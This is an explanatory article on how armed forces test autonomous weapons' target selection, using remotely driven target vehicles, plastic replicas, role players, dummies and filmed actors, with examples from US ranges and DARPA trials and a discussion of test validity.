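# Testing autonomous target selection with remote-controlled vehicles and staged people

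## What is a test of autonomous target selection, and why does it use stand-ins?

A test of autonomous target selection examines the step in which a weapon's software, rather than a person, decides which of the objects in view to attack. Armed forces and manufacturers hold these tests on closed ranges, where remotely driven vehicles stand in for enemy vehicles and people act as soldiers or civilians. The testers keep an independent record, called the ground truth, of what each object was, where it was and when, and compare the weapon's choice with it.

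Outsiders cannot easily tell how far armed forces already rely on such weapons. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. But the US military wrote in its targeting doctrine, revised that April, that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

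### From detection to attack

A test might take place on a strip of dry grassland two kilometres long. Two unoccupied target vehicles, with plywood and sheet metal giving them the outline of armoured carriers, move slowly along a track. A driver in a hut steers each one by radio. An unoccupied white civilian pickup with a tarpaulin over its load is parked beside a barn. Three role players are in view at a safe distance from all the vehicles, two in uniform with dummy rifles and one in work clothes with a spade. A small drone takes off, carrying a camera and a computer but no explosive. Its instructions are to attack only armoured carriers inside the strip. A safety pilot can take over at any moment, but otherwise the drone operates without human help.

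The order fixes what counts as a non-target, meaning any person or object that the drone must not select. The pickup is one, and so is the man with the spade. But the two soldiers are non-targets as well, because the order was for carriers. (A different order would make them targets, and the same flight would then earn a different score.)

The software first detects objects by marking which patches of the image are objects rather than grass. Suppose it marks five of the six objects and misses a soldier who is lying down. It then classifies each marked patch by giving it a label, usually with a confidence score. It labels the two target vehicles as carriers, and also the pickup, because of the tarpaulin. Next, it selects one of the objects labelled "carrier" by some rule, perhaps choosing the nearest or the one with the highest confidence score. In this case, it selects the pickup. Everything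 after that is the attack, in which the drone tracks the pickup, steers towards it and strikes it squarely on the bonnet.

This is a wrongful selection, meaning that the system chose to attack something that is not a target. The flying is faultless, but the accuracy of the strike only makes the outcome worse.

Suppose the drone flies the same test twice more. On the second flight it again chooses the pickup, but in the last seconds a target vehicle drives across its path, the tracker switches to that vehicle, and the drone hits it. On the third flight it correctly chooses a target vehicle, but a gust blows the drone into the grass. Counting hits on target vehicles would score the second flight as a success and the third as a failure, even though the drone chose correctly only on the third.

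To do better, the testers need to know what the software had chosen, and when, as well as what the drone struck. In *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for systems that use AI or act autonomously, the US Department of Defense tells its test organisations to collect data on how a system perceives its surroundings, processes the logic that follows and carries out its task. A full log of this data would also help them find where a fault occurred. In the first flight, the selection rule worked as its designers intended, but the software had already mistaken a tarpaulin for armour. The soldier in the grass is a different problem, because the software never detected him. No later step could take him into account, even if he had been lying next to the vehicle it chose.

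### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most writers use the definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which also sets testing requirements. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Here "engage" means attack, and "select" means identify an individual target, or a specific group of targets, to attack. The drone selected a target in this sense when it settled on the pickup.

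The drone still counts as autonomous even though it has a safety pilot. The department counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets without further input from a person, even if that person can override it. It calls autonomous weapons that a person can override "operator-supervised".

With a remotely piloted weapon, a person somewhere else watches the video, picks the target and flies the aircraft to it. A range test of that weapon would tell the testers something about the pilot's eye for carriers and nothing about the software's. (The two categories can overlap, because remote piloting is a matter of who controls the aircraft. An aircraft with a distant pilot could still carry software that chooses targets.)

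A weapon that only follows a target chosen by a person is harder to distinguish from one that selects its own. The department calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, though many of its functions may be automatic: finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking those the operator has picked, timing the shot and homing in at the end. If an operator had tapped one of the target vehicles on a screen and the drone had then followed it down, a spectator would have seen the same dive and impact, but the test would not have involved autonomous target selection.

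The wording of an order can determine whether a person or the software selects the target. Under the directive, an operator may choose a specific group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon that attacks it remains semi-autonomous. A class of object, such as a given model of tank, does not count as a specific group. With "attack those two carriers", a person has selected the targets, while "attack carriers inside this strip" leaves the selection to the software. Readers therefore need to know the order given in a range test to understand what was tested.

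Some weapons cross this line during a single flight. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates software that recommends targets to a person from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. It places what the trade calls "last mile targeting" between the two, for weapons that have only limited autonomy or have lost their connection to the operator. A drone in this middle category may just keep following the target that a person gave it before the radio failed. Or it may pick a new target when the old one disappears behind a barn, in which case there is autonomous target selection to test.

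Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) write in *Meaningful Human Command* that the directive's definition is the most commonly cited, but that no definition or benchmark for a fully autonomous weapon is universally accepted, and that most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, likewise complains that nobody can agree on what the term means. Even the directive's wording has changed slightly. The 2012 version, quoted in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, had "human operator" where the current one has "operator", but the 2023 glossary still defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". These disagreements matter a good deal to treaty lawyers, but a tester only needs to ask whether a person or the software made the choice in a given run.

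The directive has a related term, unintended engagement, for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. This overlaps with wrongful selection, but either can happen without the other. If the drone dives at the pickup and the safety pilot pulls it away, the drone has made a wrongful selection but no unintended engagement has occurred. If the gust on the third flight had blown the drone into a role player, that would have been an unintended engagement without a wrongful selection.

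### Why testers use stand-ins

The most obvious reason for using stand-ins is safety. A drone at full speed can kill even without explosive, so a vehicle that has to move and then be hit must have nobody in it.

Real enemy equipment is also scarce. An army may own a handful of captured or purchased vehicles, some of which no longer run, and it will not want to wreck one per flight when a test calls for dozens of flights. So testers build stand-ins, and somebody has to judge whether they are good enough. According to AcqNotes' *Operational Test and Evaluation*, a practitioners' summary of US procurement rules, American operational tests may use only "validated, accredited threat representations" unless the Pentagon's testing director has been party to an exception. Roughly, this means that somebody has compared the stand-in with the real equipment and an authority has accepted it for that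 use.

The last reason for using stand-ins is that testers can know what the system was choosing among. After a strike in battle, it can be impossible to establish what a burnt-out vehicle was, who was using it, or what else was in the camera's view when the system selected it. On a range, the testers put every object there themselves, so they can tell, for example, that the third patch from the left was a pickup and that selecting it was an error.

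Simulation also solves the first two problems, and more cheaply, but a simulated tarpaulin has only the folds and glare that a programmer gave it. The Department of Defense wants test plans for AI-enabled systems to include simulation, particularly for rare or dangerous conditions, but only as a complement to live data and after the simulation itself has been validated.

Calling stand-ins "decoys" can cause confusion because the word has two uses. In military usage, a decoy is a fake target meant to fool the enemy, such as an inflatable tank. The Department of Defense lists decoys in its directive, along with jamming and spoofing, among the enemy actions that can make a weapon fail. Journalists also use the word for the remotely driven vehicles in a range test. A headline that a drone "destroyed three decoys" could therefore describe either success or failure, because a drone that picks a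 target vehicle dressed as an enemy carrier has worked as intended, while one that picks an inflatable tank has been fooled.

Whether an object is a target or a decoy depends on what the testers have recorded it as representing. The same plywood carrier could serve as a target vehicle in one test and as a decoy in the next. A drone that could recognize the carrier as fake would do well in the decoy test, but in the target test the testers would mark it down for ignoring an enemy vehicle.

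### Demonstrations, developmental tests and operational tests

A test measures how often a system fails, so the record has to include the bad flights. Some events on a range with a drone and target vehicles are instead demonstrations, staged to show that a system can do something. One good flight is enough for that, and the organisers choose the scene, the weather and very often the flight that the public sees. For example, a firm showing its drone to visitors on the grassland would have good reason not to use the tarpaulin.

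Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that this work should begin while officials are still writing the requirements, so that the key ones are measurable, testable and achievable. For autonomous systems, they are often none of these. The department's list of faults includes requirements that are too broad, too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. For example, no drone can clearly pass or fail the requirement "shall not select civilian vehicles" until somebody specifies which vehicles, at what distance, in what light, and what error rate is acceptable. A drone that mistakes tarpaulins for armour can also fully meet a specification that doesn't mention covered loads.

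Operational testing checks whether a system works for the people who will use it, in conditions like those of war. The US Code, as published on the government site GovInfo, describes it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to establish whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say in a glossary that it "assesses when and where the system will work". In an operational test on the grassland, ordinary soldiers with the usual training would launch the drone instead of the firm's engineers, and the drivers in the hut would behave as an enemy might.

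Traditionally, the manufacturer tests a system first, followed by developmental tests and then operational ones. The Department of Defense now wants these stages to overlap and to continue after the system enters service. The stages remain distinct because they require different measurements. The department distinguishes measures of performance, such as the share of images labeled correctly, which suit an AI component, from measures of effectiveness, which suit the whole system on a mission. Good performance figures do not guarantee effectiveness. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module or system "may not correlate directly to operational performance".

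In September 2026 the Pentagon set up Project Agincourt to speed up its adoption of autonomous systems. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems grow and which the department drops, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. A competition can show which of five drones is best, but not how often that drone selects the wrong target, unless somebody also counts the errors. The testing may also lack independence. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a single task force for operational testing, training and deployment, so the body that tests a weapon operationally would also deploy it.

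### Three senses of validity

Validity is the degree to which a test supports the conclusion someone draws from it. For target selection, the term has three senses, and a test can be valid in one sense but not in another.

A test of target selection has construct validity if it actually measures selection. A count of hits does not, for the reasons already given. Neither does a scene in which every object is a legitimate target. Without the pickup and the role players on the grassland, the drone could choose at random and never make a mistake. Counting only wrongful selections is also inadequate, because a drone that selects nothing makes none. The Department of Defense guards against this mistake in its directive by specifying that reducing failures to an acceptable level "does not mean" never engaging targets.

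Internal validity is the soundness of the result for the scene that the testers staged. If the drone chooses a target vehicle over the pickup on all ten flights, it may be recognising the outline of a carrier. But the target vehicles were moving and the pickup was parked on every flight, so software that merely favours moving objects would have scored the same. The developers may also have trained the software on film of those same plywood carriers. To guard against this, the Department of Defense requires an independent test dataset, which shares no examples with the training data and which the developers never see. The equivalent on a range would be a layout and a set of vehicles that are new to the developers.

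Finally, a result may be sound for one scene but fail to carry over to others, which is a problem of external validity. The maker of a weapon normally claims that it works within an operating envelope, a stated range of places, weather, targets, non-targets and enemy behaviour. A test on one strip of grass covers very little of that range. With older weapons, engineers could often reason from the design to conditions they had not tried. This is much harder with software that draws its logic from training examples. The department notes in its manual that such models depend heavily on operating conditions, in ways that are difficult to anticipate, and in its guidebook that opaque components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". Testers therefore have to try a blue tarpaulin to find out whether it has the same effect as a green one. The manual suggests measuring how closely the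 test data match the environment in which the system will work, and including examples unlike anything in the training set as well as familiar ones.

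## How do remote-controlled target vehicles work, and what do they imitate?

A target vehicle is usually an ordinary truck or armoured vehicle with motors attached to its controls, so that a computer or a distant driver can operate them. On the imagined strip of grassland, a driver in a hut steers each one by radio. US Navy crews used a similar method at China Lake, a weapons range in California's Mojave Desert, but found that accuracy and dependability varied with the driver. In the mid-2000s the range's engineers built the Shoot-able Remote Threat Ground Target (SRTGT), a pickup truck that follows a recorded route with nobody steering it. The fullest public account is the Naval Air Systems Command article *Ground vehicles join unmanned arsenal at NAWCWD*. The Navy designed the truck to meet test requirements from 2005 that stretched what target vehicles could do, and says that it moves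 like a real threat, is good value and is very easy to use.

### A test day with the Navy's pickup

The crew starts the day with a full check of the truck and its controls. Five motors operate the mechanical functions, such as putting the truck into gear. A box of electronics receives the operator's commands by radio, and two antennas on the roof handle the radio link and GPS. The system is vulnerable to desert heat. The first generation relied on the truck's own air conditioning to prevent overheating, so the crew had to check the air conditioning as well as the brakes and shock absorbers.

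Next, an operator drives the route from the cab while the onboard computer records it. The operator then gets out, moves to a portable station and has the truck repeat the route. The operator can also set the truck's acceleration, braking, turning force and speed, which can reach 75 mph (120 km/h) if the ground allows. The team says the truck takes exactly the same route every time and stops within inches of the chosen spot.

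This precision is useful for testing target selection because testers can try two versions of a drone's software on almost the same scene. If one picks the target vehicle and the other picks a parked pickup, the testers can be fairly sure that the software caused the difference. But ten good runs on one route don't show how well the drone would do on others.

The radio link works at 900 megahertz and needs a clear line of sight. If the truck loses contact, it comes to a safe stop and waits for the signal to return, unless a computer command overrides this. This protects people on the range but can spoil a trial. If a truck stops behind a rise, the drone may treat it differently from a moving one, so the testers need to know that it stopped and when.

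To identify which vehicle the drone selected, testers need a log of where each vehicle was and when. The truck already uses GPS, and a record of its positions and times could supply part of this ground truth. The truck's clock also needs to match the drone's. At 75 mph a truck covers about 34 metres in a second, so a one-second difference between the clocks would put its logged position 34 metres from where the drone saw it. In a convoy with vehicles about that far apart, testers would record the wrong vehicle as the drone's choice.

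Despite its name, the SRTGT truck tows a trailer that serves as the target, and the Navy tries not to hit the truck itself. A blast shield in the truck's bed protects the cab and electronics. A 2010 NAVAIR slide shows the truck towing a Jeep-shaped target. The US Air Force has used the same arrangement. *Cannon debuts latest in moving target technology* (Engblom, 2013) describes a $180,000 GPS-guided truck that towed a target across a New Mexico range while aircraft fired 40-millimetre rounds at it.

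Towing works well when a person aims the weapon and knows which object to hit. A drone that selects its own target sees two objects, and unless its orders or its training separate them, it may well choose the truck. The testers therefore have to decide in advance whether the truck counts as a target or a non-target. They also have to correct the log for the length of the tow, because the GPS antenna is on the truck's roof. (If they only want to test selection, they can avoid most of the damage. The drone has made its choice before it strikes, so the safety pilot can pull it away once the choice is on record.)

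When a strike goes ahead, the crew has to repair or replace whatever it damages. Autonomous Solutions, Inc.'s *ASI successfully delivers two autonomous target vehicles to Luke AFB* (2009) describes self-driving SUVs with parts that crews can swap after live fire and control units they can move to another vehicle within hours. For tests that will destroy the vehicle, Army Technology reports that the company Kairos Autonomi developed a cheaper kit that only allows remote driving.

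By 2015 the China Lake team was also working on a new version of SRTGT that crews could install in other vehicles, according to *US Navy Tests New Generation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Rees, 2015). The Navy expected this version to cool itself. Several full systems were then in use around the United States. Public accounts of SRTGT appear to end in 2015.

### From one truck to a convoy

A test of selection needs several vehicles in view, preferably moving, and until recently that meant a lot of drivers.

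At the Precision Impact Range Area of Edwards Air Force Base in California, staff drove the target vehicles themselves during tests of how well sensors find targets. An array of ten vehicles took the whole team and usually some borrowed people, range official John Streets told Aerotech News. Convoys were particularly tiring because the drivers had to drive slowly over uneven ground. In April 2019, engineers from Autonomous Solutions, a Utah company, surveyed the range and measured a pickup, a Humvee and a heavy army truck for conversion to remote control. Their kit would turn the steering wheel and move the gear selector, and a network of radios along the tracks would carry the commands. Streets expected two people to run all ten vehicles, which would free the others to close roads and set out reflectors.

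The Air Force paid $50,000 for a first phase in 2018 and awarded $648,000 for the second, according to Autonomous Solutions, Inc. Staff expected a trial in mid-November 2019. Neither the company nor the base appears to have published a result, and it is unclear whether the trial took place, so the figure of two people for ten vehicles is only a forecast.

The lack of a report is weak evidence that the kit failed. Ten years earlier, the company had delivered its two SUVs to Luke Air Force Base, with a control station more than 50 miles away and software to keep the vehicles from colliding. Streets also mentioned that Edwards had considered automating its targets about 12 years before and had chosen not to. But running two vehicles is much easier than running ten of different kinds, and crowded scenes would become affordable only with the larger number.

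The Air Force tried again in 2021. Macey (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Targets to be Developed for U.S. Air Force*, reported that the American supplier Mountain Horse Solutions and two British firms had won a nine-month contract to convert vehicles for self-driving convoys. The Air Force would use the convoys, made up of several types of vehicle moving at speed, to train pilots and assess munitions. The partners were due to demonstrate a prototype that spring, and success could have led to a supply contract of up to ten years. Again, only the announcements seem to be public.

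That contract required the vehicles to work without GPS, as they would have to on a range where testers jam satellite signals the way an enemy would. The jamming would also prevent testers from recording each vehicle's position with GPS, as they usually do, so they would need another method, perhaps cameras or survey instruments beside the track.

### A robot that looks like a civilian pickup

Kratos' product page, *High Mobility Ground Targets (HMGT)*, lists three ways to control a converted vehicle: remote driving, path following and autonomous operation. Marathon Targets builds autonomous robots for shooting practice. Its T100 vehicle target travels at up to 50 km/h, stops when hit and can give off heat for thermal cameras, according to Ebbutt's *Autonomous robots from Marathon Targets in trials for FPV UAV target training*. Customers can change its appearance, and one version looks like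 a civilian pickup. According to an earlier report in Janes, a special forces client requested the pickup version.

The company also makes robot infantry. Its vice-president for Europe, Nate Whelan, told a London conference that one operator can control "dozens of robots" without a line of sight to them. The robots drive themselves, avoid collisions and communicate with one another to play out a scenario. By spring 2025, initial trials in the United States and Europe were using the robots as targets for loitering munitions, which circle an area before attacking, and for drones that a pilot flies using an onboard camera.

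These trials were meant to train people, not to test how software chooses targets, and the claims about the robots' abilities come from the company that sells them. FedScoop's *Secret Service wants more AI robots for target practice* reported in 2026 that the Secret Service planned to spend up to $20 million on robotic targets. Only one of the 13 targets in the planned system is a vehicle.

The special forces client presumably wanted a pickup to shoot at, but in a test of target selection the same robot could also represent a farmer's truck. Repeating a run would be harder, because robots that react to one another may not produce the same scene twice. A tester can plan where the China Lake truck will be at each moment, but with a dozen reacting robots, the tester has to check each one's log afterwards to find out where it was.

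### What a stand-in must reproduce

A target vehicle only needs to resemble the real one in ways that the weapon's sensors can detect. An object's signature is the pattern that a sensor picks up from it. *Overview of the Targets Management Office* (Hatchett, 2012) reproduces a checklist that the US Army office used for its ground targets, which then numbered 250. The checklist covers the target's size, its visual, infrared, radar and acoustic signatures, and whether it can drive and turn its turret.

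Testers broadly have three kinds of stand-in: a converted truck, a replica made of light sheet material, and a real foreign vehicle that an army has captured or bought.

| What must match | Converted truck | Plywood, plastic or fibreglass replica | Captured or purchased vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Exact for a truck, wrong for a tank | Good from a distance, weaker close up | Exact for that model |
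| Heat | Real engine and exhaust, in a truck's pattern | Needs heaters | Real, if the engine runs |
| Radar return | Real metal, in a truck's pattern | Needs metal strips, foil or plates | Real |
| Movement | A truck's | That of the trailer or chassis underneath | Real, if the vehicle still drives |
| Company of other vehicles | Possible with enough kits or drivers | Cheap to multiply, but each needs something to move it | Difficult, because few are available |

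Shape seems the easiest of these to copy, but whether a copy is good enough depends on where the sensor is. In the U.S. Army's *TERRAIN TRACKS*, soldiers fired at two truck targets on remotely operated platforms. The distant one was a flat cutout of a truck's side, and the closer one had a fuller shape. Both stood on stilts several feet above the ground. A cutout may be enough for a rifleman who sees it from the side, but from a drone overhead it would look like little more than a line. *Low-Cost, High Fidelity Ground Vehicle Targets for Test & Evaluation* (Sanders, Finley and Hoffman, 2018) reports that the Army's replicas began as partly flat gunnery targets and later became full-scale and three-dimensional.

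Those replicas are made of corrugated plastic sheets that slot together. The first three represented the Soviet-designed T-72 tank, BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and BTR-80 troop carrier, and the Army validated how each one looked to cameras, thermal sensors and radar. Sanders and his co-authors' evidence includes a photograph of a plastic T-72 beside a real one, taken from a kilometre away at nine o'clock on a clear morning. The resemblance matters, but the photograph covers one distance and one kind of light, and the authors work for the programme or its contractor. The photograph also only lets people judge the likeness by eye, while software may rely on a texture or an edge that people ignore. A more telling check would be to run the weapon's own software on both vehicles and compare its labels and confidence scores.

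Heat is harder to imitate because it changes through the day. A thermal camera shows a tank's warm engine, its exhaust and whatever the sun has heated. A plastic replica has no engine, and its hull warms and cools faster than thick steel. *White Sands builds 'enemy tanks' on budget* (Hamilton, 2013) reports that engineers at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico put heaters inside a plastic T-72. Heaters can put a warm patch where the engine should be, but a morning test would not show whether the rest of the hull looks right at dusk.

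Plastic also reflects very little radar, so the White Sands team added metal strips, foil and plating to bring the replica's radar return closer to that of a real tank. For a sensor that can distinguish parts of a vehicle, the strong reflections must also come from the right places, which change as the vehicle turns.

Some sensors detect a vehicle's magnetic signature or radar transmissions. *Mobile Ground Targets & Virtual Targets* (Finley, 2009) lists a plastic T-80 tank that reproduces both the magnetic signature and the appearance of the real one. Air-defence vehicles transmit radar signals, so a design in a briefing published by NDIA, the US defence industry association, combined a plastic vehicle with working transmitters.

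The White Sands replica could cross a range, but it did not move like a tank. Its light utility chassis, like those that golf-course staff drive, had wheels and so did not turn, rock or throw up dust as a tank on tracks does. A real tank moves correctly but is much harder to convert to remote control. When Kratos converted a T-72 for the US Army, its engineers had to cope with the force needed to work the steering levers, as well as with vibration, heat and dust, according to *Russian tank becomes U.S. Army unmanned target vehicle* (Tomkins, 2017).

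Testing target vehicles in groups matters because vehicles in war rarely appear alone. A tank may travel with fuel trucks, and a civilian car may get caught between them. If testers always put the tank at the head of the column, software that just picks the first vehicle will appear to work. Testers can only discover this flaw by changing the order, which requires enough vehicles to form a column.

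Sometimes the truck itself represents the enemy vehicle. In 2009 the Army's target fleet included ten civilian trucks made by Mitsubishi, Nissan and Toyota, and Finley lists machine guns and anti-aircraft guns that crews could mount on them. A pair of these trucks, one with a gun and one without, would make an unusually good test of selection because they otherwise have the same shape, heat and movement. A drone that reliably chooses the armed truck has probably responded to the gun.

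### Fidelity, cost and the number that can be destroyed

Real foreign vehicles are scarce and expensive to run and convert, and sometimes there are none for sale. Technicians at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona build replicas of weapons they have never seen by working out the dimensions from photographs, according to Henderson (2021), in *Right on target*. Their supervisor, Randy Ehrlich, said that newer sensors "can detect what's real and what's fake", so the replicas have to keep improving.

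Better replicas cost more, and testers need money for quantity too. The U.S. Army's *Target Systems Development* (2019), a budget document, describes its targets as "often destroyed in use". It requested about $1.8 million for the ground-target project in the 2020 financial year. As a rough comparison, that would have bought ten trucks at the price the Air Force paid in 2013. (The project mainly pays for developing and maintaining targets, and the programmes that use them contribute their own funds, so this is not the number that the Army could afford to lose.)

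Published figures for the savings from replicas are less helpful. Hamilton's article puts the savings at "$100 or thousands of dollars", which must be a misprint. Defense Daily's *Army Offices Develop New, Realistic Tank Target Family* gives "hundreds to thousands of dollars", which is still surprisingly little if the alternative is a working tank. Sanders and colleagues note that the plastic replicas travel flat in crates, last for years with little maintenance and are easy to throw away. Their later, simplified versions are somewhat less accurate in shape. Steel targets take more effort to build but survive better, and the Yuma shop puts their reusability at 80%.

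How closely a target must imitate a real vehicle depends on the weapon's sensors. If a drone carries only an ordinary camera, a convincing radar return is a waste of money, and the testers would do better to buy more vehicle shells in different colours and states of repair. If the maker later adds a thermal camera, the same shells may no longer be adequate, and testers will be able to infer little about the new version from the earlier results.

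Testers can also use real vehicles and copies together. They might fly the drone many times over one real tank without striking it, and over a plastic copy in the same places, to see whether the software treats them alike. If it does, they can use copies for the flights that end in a strike. The Army similarly uses a fleet that Finley describes as a mix of real vehicles and surrogates of varying fidelity. One surrogate has a locally made cab and rocket launcher on the real chassis of a Russian launcher truck.

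Civilian vehicles are cheap and easy to find, so testers may use real cars as non-targets but plastic tanks as targets. A drone could then choose correctly every time by picking whatever looks artificial, but this method would fail against real tanks. To rule it out, the testers would need to include some plastic cars among the non-targets or at least one real tank among the targets.

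## How are people staged as soldiers and civilians?

Testers can stage people with role players, dummies, robot figures or recorded footage of actors. The choice depends mainly on whether the weapon will actually strike. A stand-in for a tank needs the tank's shape, heat and movement, but whether a person is a target can depend on what they are doing or which side they are on, and a camera may not show either.

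### Role players in a mock village

Role players let testers try the software on real people moving among walls, doorways and parked cars. Testers cannot use live force, but they can record whether the software detected each person, what label it gave them and whom it would have selected.

The best-known public example took place on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, in August 2016, in a project run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* (Rosenberg and Markoff, 2016), a New York Times article, describes a day of the trials. A small, unarmed drone with six rotors, of a kind sold on Amazon, flew without a remote pilot through a replica of a Middle Eastern village with a mosque-like building. People told it where to go and what to look for, and its software controlled how it did so. It was looking for about half a dozen men who carried replica AK-47s and pretended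 to be insurgents. At least one of them was an engineer.

A purple rectangle on the engineers' video feed showed when the drone had locked onto someone, including a man standing in shadow. The drone also found men hiding along walls, tracked moving cars and changed course to get closer to things it could not quickly identify. On one pass over the mosque, it had trouble classifying a minaret as either part of the building or an armed man.

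The reporters credit the drone with a "spooky ability to discern soldier from civilian", but they describe only one unarmed person in any detail. A photographer was crouching with a camera raised to eye level and pointed at the drone, and the software correctly classified the photographer as no threat. This was a hard case, since human soldiers have made fatal mistakes in the same situation. The reporters don't say whether the photographer was part of the script. They also don't give the number of flights, unarmed people in the village or errors, so it's unclear how often the trouble with the minaret occurred.

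The software had been in development for about a year, and vision software has improved enormously since, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current systems. In this village, the insurgents were the only people with rifles, so a drone that simply looked for rifles would have done well. The test could not have shown whether the drone would spare a villager who owned a rifle, and better software would not fix that weakness in the staging.

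### Dummies and robot figures

Testers replace the role players with dummies when the weapon is going to strike. A plain dummy shows an ordinary camera a human outline in clothes. Testers can measure how far away the software detects the dummy, whether it selects the dummy over other objects, and where the weapon lands. A thermal camera may barely see a plain dummy that has cooled to air temperature, so a test of that sensor needs a heated one.

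Dummies stay where the testers put them, whereas living people shift their weight, turn their heads and walk off. Software that relies on movement may therefore mistake a dummy for part of the background. Robot figures, such as those Marathon Targets makes for shooting practice, can cross a street in a group and scatter when one of them is hit. Testers can use them to measure tracking as well as detection with live force, but this damages the robots. The robots also drive instead of walking, and they cannot put down a rifle unless somebody has built them to do so.

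A dummy counts as a soldier only because the testers dressed it as one. If they swap its uniform for a work jacket and the software changes its choice, they have learned that the software responds to clothing. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the software can recognise a soldier.

### Recorded footage of actors

Testers can also film actors once and run any number of programs on the footage. The most carefully documented public example comes from surveillance rather than weapons. *MEVA* (Corona, Osterdahl and colleagues, 2020) describes three weeks of filming with about 100 actors at the Muscatatuck Urban Training Center, an Indiana National Guard site with real streets and buildings. The crew used 38 ground cameras and two drones. Every actor carried a GPS logger, and the crew photographed each one daily, front and back, with and without a coat, to identify them later. Together,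 these records provide about as good a ground truth for people as testers can get. The team then labelled 144 hours of footage for 37 activities, from opening a door to abandoning a package.

Researchers can use footage to test whether software detects a person and recognises an activity, but not what a drone would do next, because the crew has already chosen the camera's path. The Cape Cod drone flew closer when its results were uncertain, but software analysing a recording can't move the camera.

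*Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) reports that real security footage showing handguns is difficult to find. The researchers used 12 YouTube clips, including shooting practice, and scenes from the video game Watch Dogs 2. For *Eye in the Sky* (2018), 25 people aged 18 to 25 acted out punching, stabbing, shooting, kicking and strangling while a drone filmed them from heights of two to eight metres. Nearly half of the 10,863 human figures in the images are performing one of these acts. On a real street, a much smaller share of people are attackers, many bystanders are older than 25, and a weapon would have to start classifying people from much further away.

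### OFFSET and people made of bar codes

DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) ran from 2017 to 2021 and staged raids on mock towns with large groups of robots. According to *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020), DARPA envisioned swarms of up to 250 air and ground vehicles helping small infantry units in cities. In the scenario for the final experiment, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, an enemy force was developing a weaponised contagion in a town of about 45 buildings. The swarm had to scout the town, overcome its defences and secure the "high value targets".

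Printed tags, a type of two-dimensional bar code, stood in for the people. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues built one of the two competing swarms for Northrop Grumman. They counted 1,901 tags at Fort Campbell, 26 of which could move (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023). The tags represented hostile fighters, medics, bombs and harmless objects, among other things. Each tag had a smaller one nested inside it. From a distance, a robot could read only the outer tag, which typically encoded just "person" or "object". It had to come closer to read the inner tag, which showed whether the person was hostile, friendly or benign. Brown and Adams (2023) report in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that drones often descended to about five metres above the ground to read the tags on the sides of buildings.

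Bluetooth signals stood in for weapons. Some tags had a small transmitter, and each of Northrop Grumman's robots carried an emitter that represented a payload, such as an anti-personnel weapon. A hostile tag could "neutralize" a robot before the robot neutralized the tag, and the robot then had to break off until a medic revived it.

The nested tags reproduced one real difficulty, since a closer look takes time and exposes the drone. But they entirely removed the difficulty of judging a person. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, explain that the software read a tag's number and looked up its meaning in a table. A tag listed as "hostile" could not stand for a farmer mistaken for a fighter, or for a fighter who had changed his mind. This was reasonable for OFFSET, whose purpose was to find out whether one person could direct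 a large swarm, and one Northrop Grumman operator did control 174 vehicles. However, a headline about a swarm that found and neutralized hostile fighters would not be evidence that the swarm could recognise one.

The raid was incomplete. Taranta and colleagues write that their ground vehicles couldn't enter buildings because of errors in sensing and positioning, so their team mostly took part in the scouting phase.

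### Why nobody sees the whole chain

Testers use live force only in tests without people, so they never observe the full sequence in which a weapon classifies a living person and then attacks.

The first reason is range safety. Before a weapon fires, range staff work out everywhere the weapon or its fragments could land and keep people out of that area. The area is larger for a weapon that chooses its own target, because staff can't be sure where the weapon will go.

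Research ethics also rules out using people as targets for an armed drone, because no review board would let a volunteer consent to it. US federal rules on research with human subjects require a board to check that the researchers have kept the risks as low as they can and that the likely benefits justify them. Participants must give informed consent and may leave at any time. Corona and colleagues went through this process just to film people. They wrote a research protocol, briefed the actors on the risks, answered their questions in small groups and collected signed forms. A weapons test may fall outside these rules if the testers study only the machine, but the safety rules still apply.

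Suppose that on the imagined strip of grassland, an unarmed drone selects a role player in uniform, logs its decision to attack and turns away at a safe distance. The next day, the same drone, now armed, strikes a dummy in the same uniform. Both tests succeed, but nobody has watched the drone fly the last 50 metres towards a living person. During that approach, the person might throw down his rifle or somebody else might run into view, and the software would have to detect this and call off the attack. The armed drone is also heavier and may fly differently, which would change what its camera sees.

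To combine the two results, the testers must assume that the software treats the dummy as it would treat a man. They can partly check this by flying the unarmed drone past both, as with a real tank and its plastic copy, but only at distances that are safe for the man.

The problem largely disappears when the target is a machine. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* describes a 2021 test in the Utah desert in which a person authorised the hunt and a drone called DroneHunter then chased an uncrewed aircraft and caught it in a net. DroneHunter's makers could watch every step. OFFSET also completed the whole sequence, but only by replacing the person with a bar code and the weapon with a radio signal.

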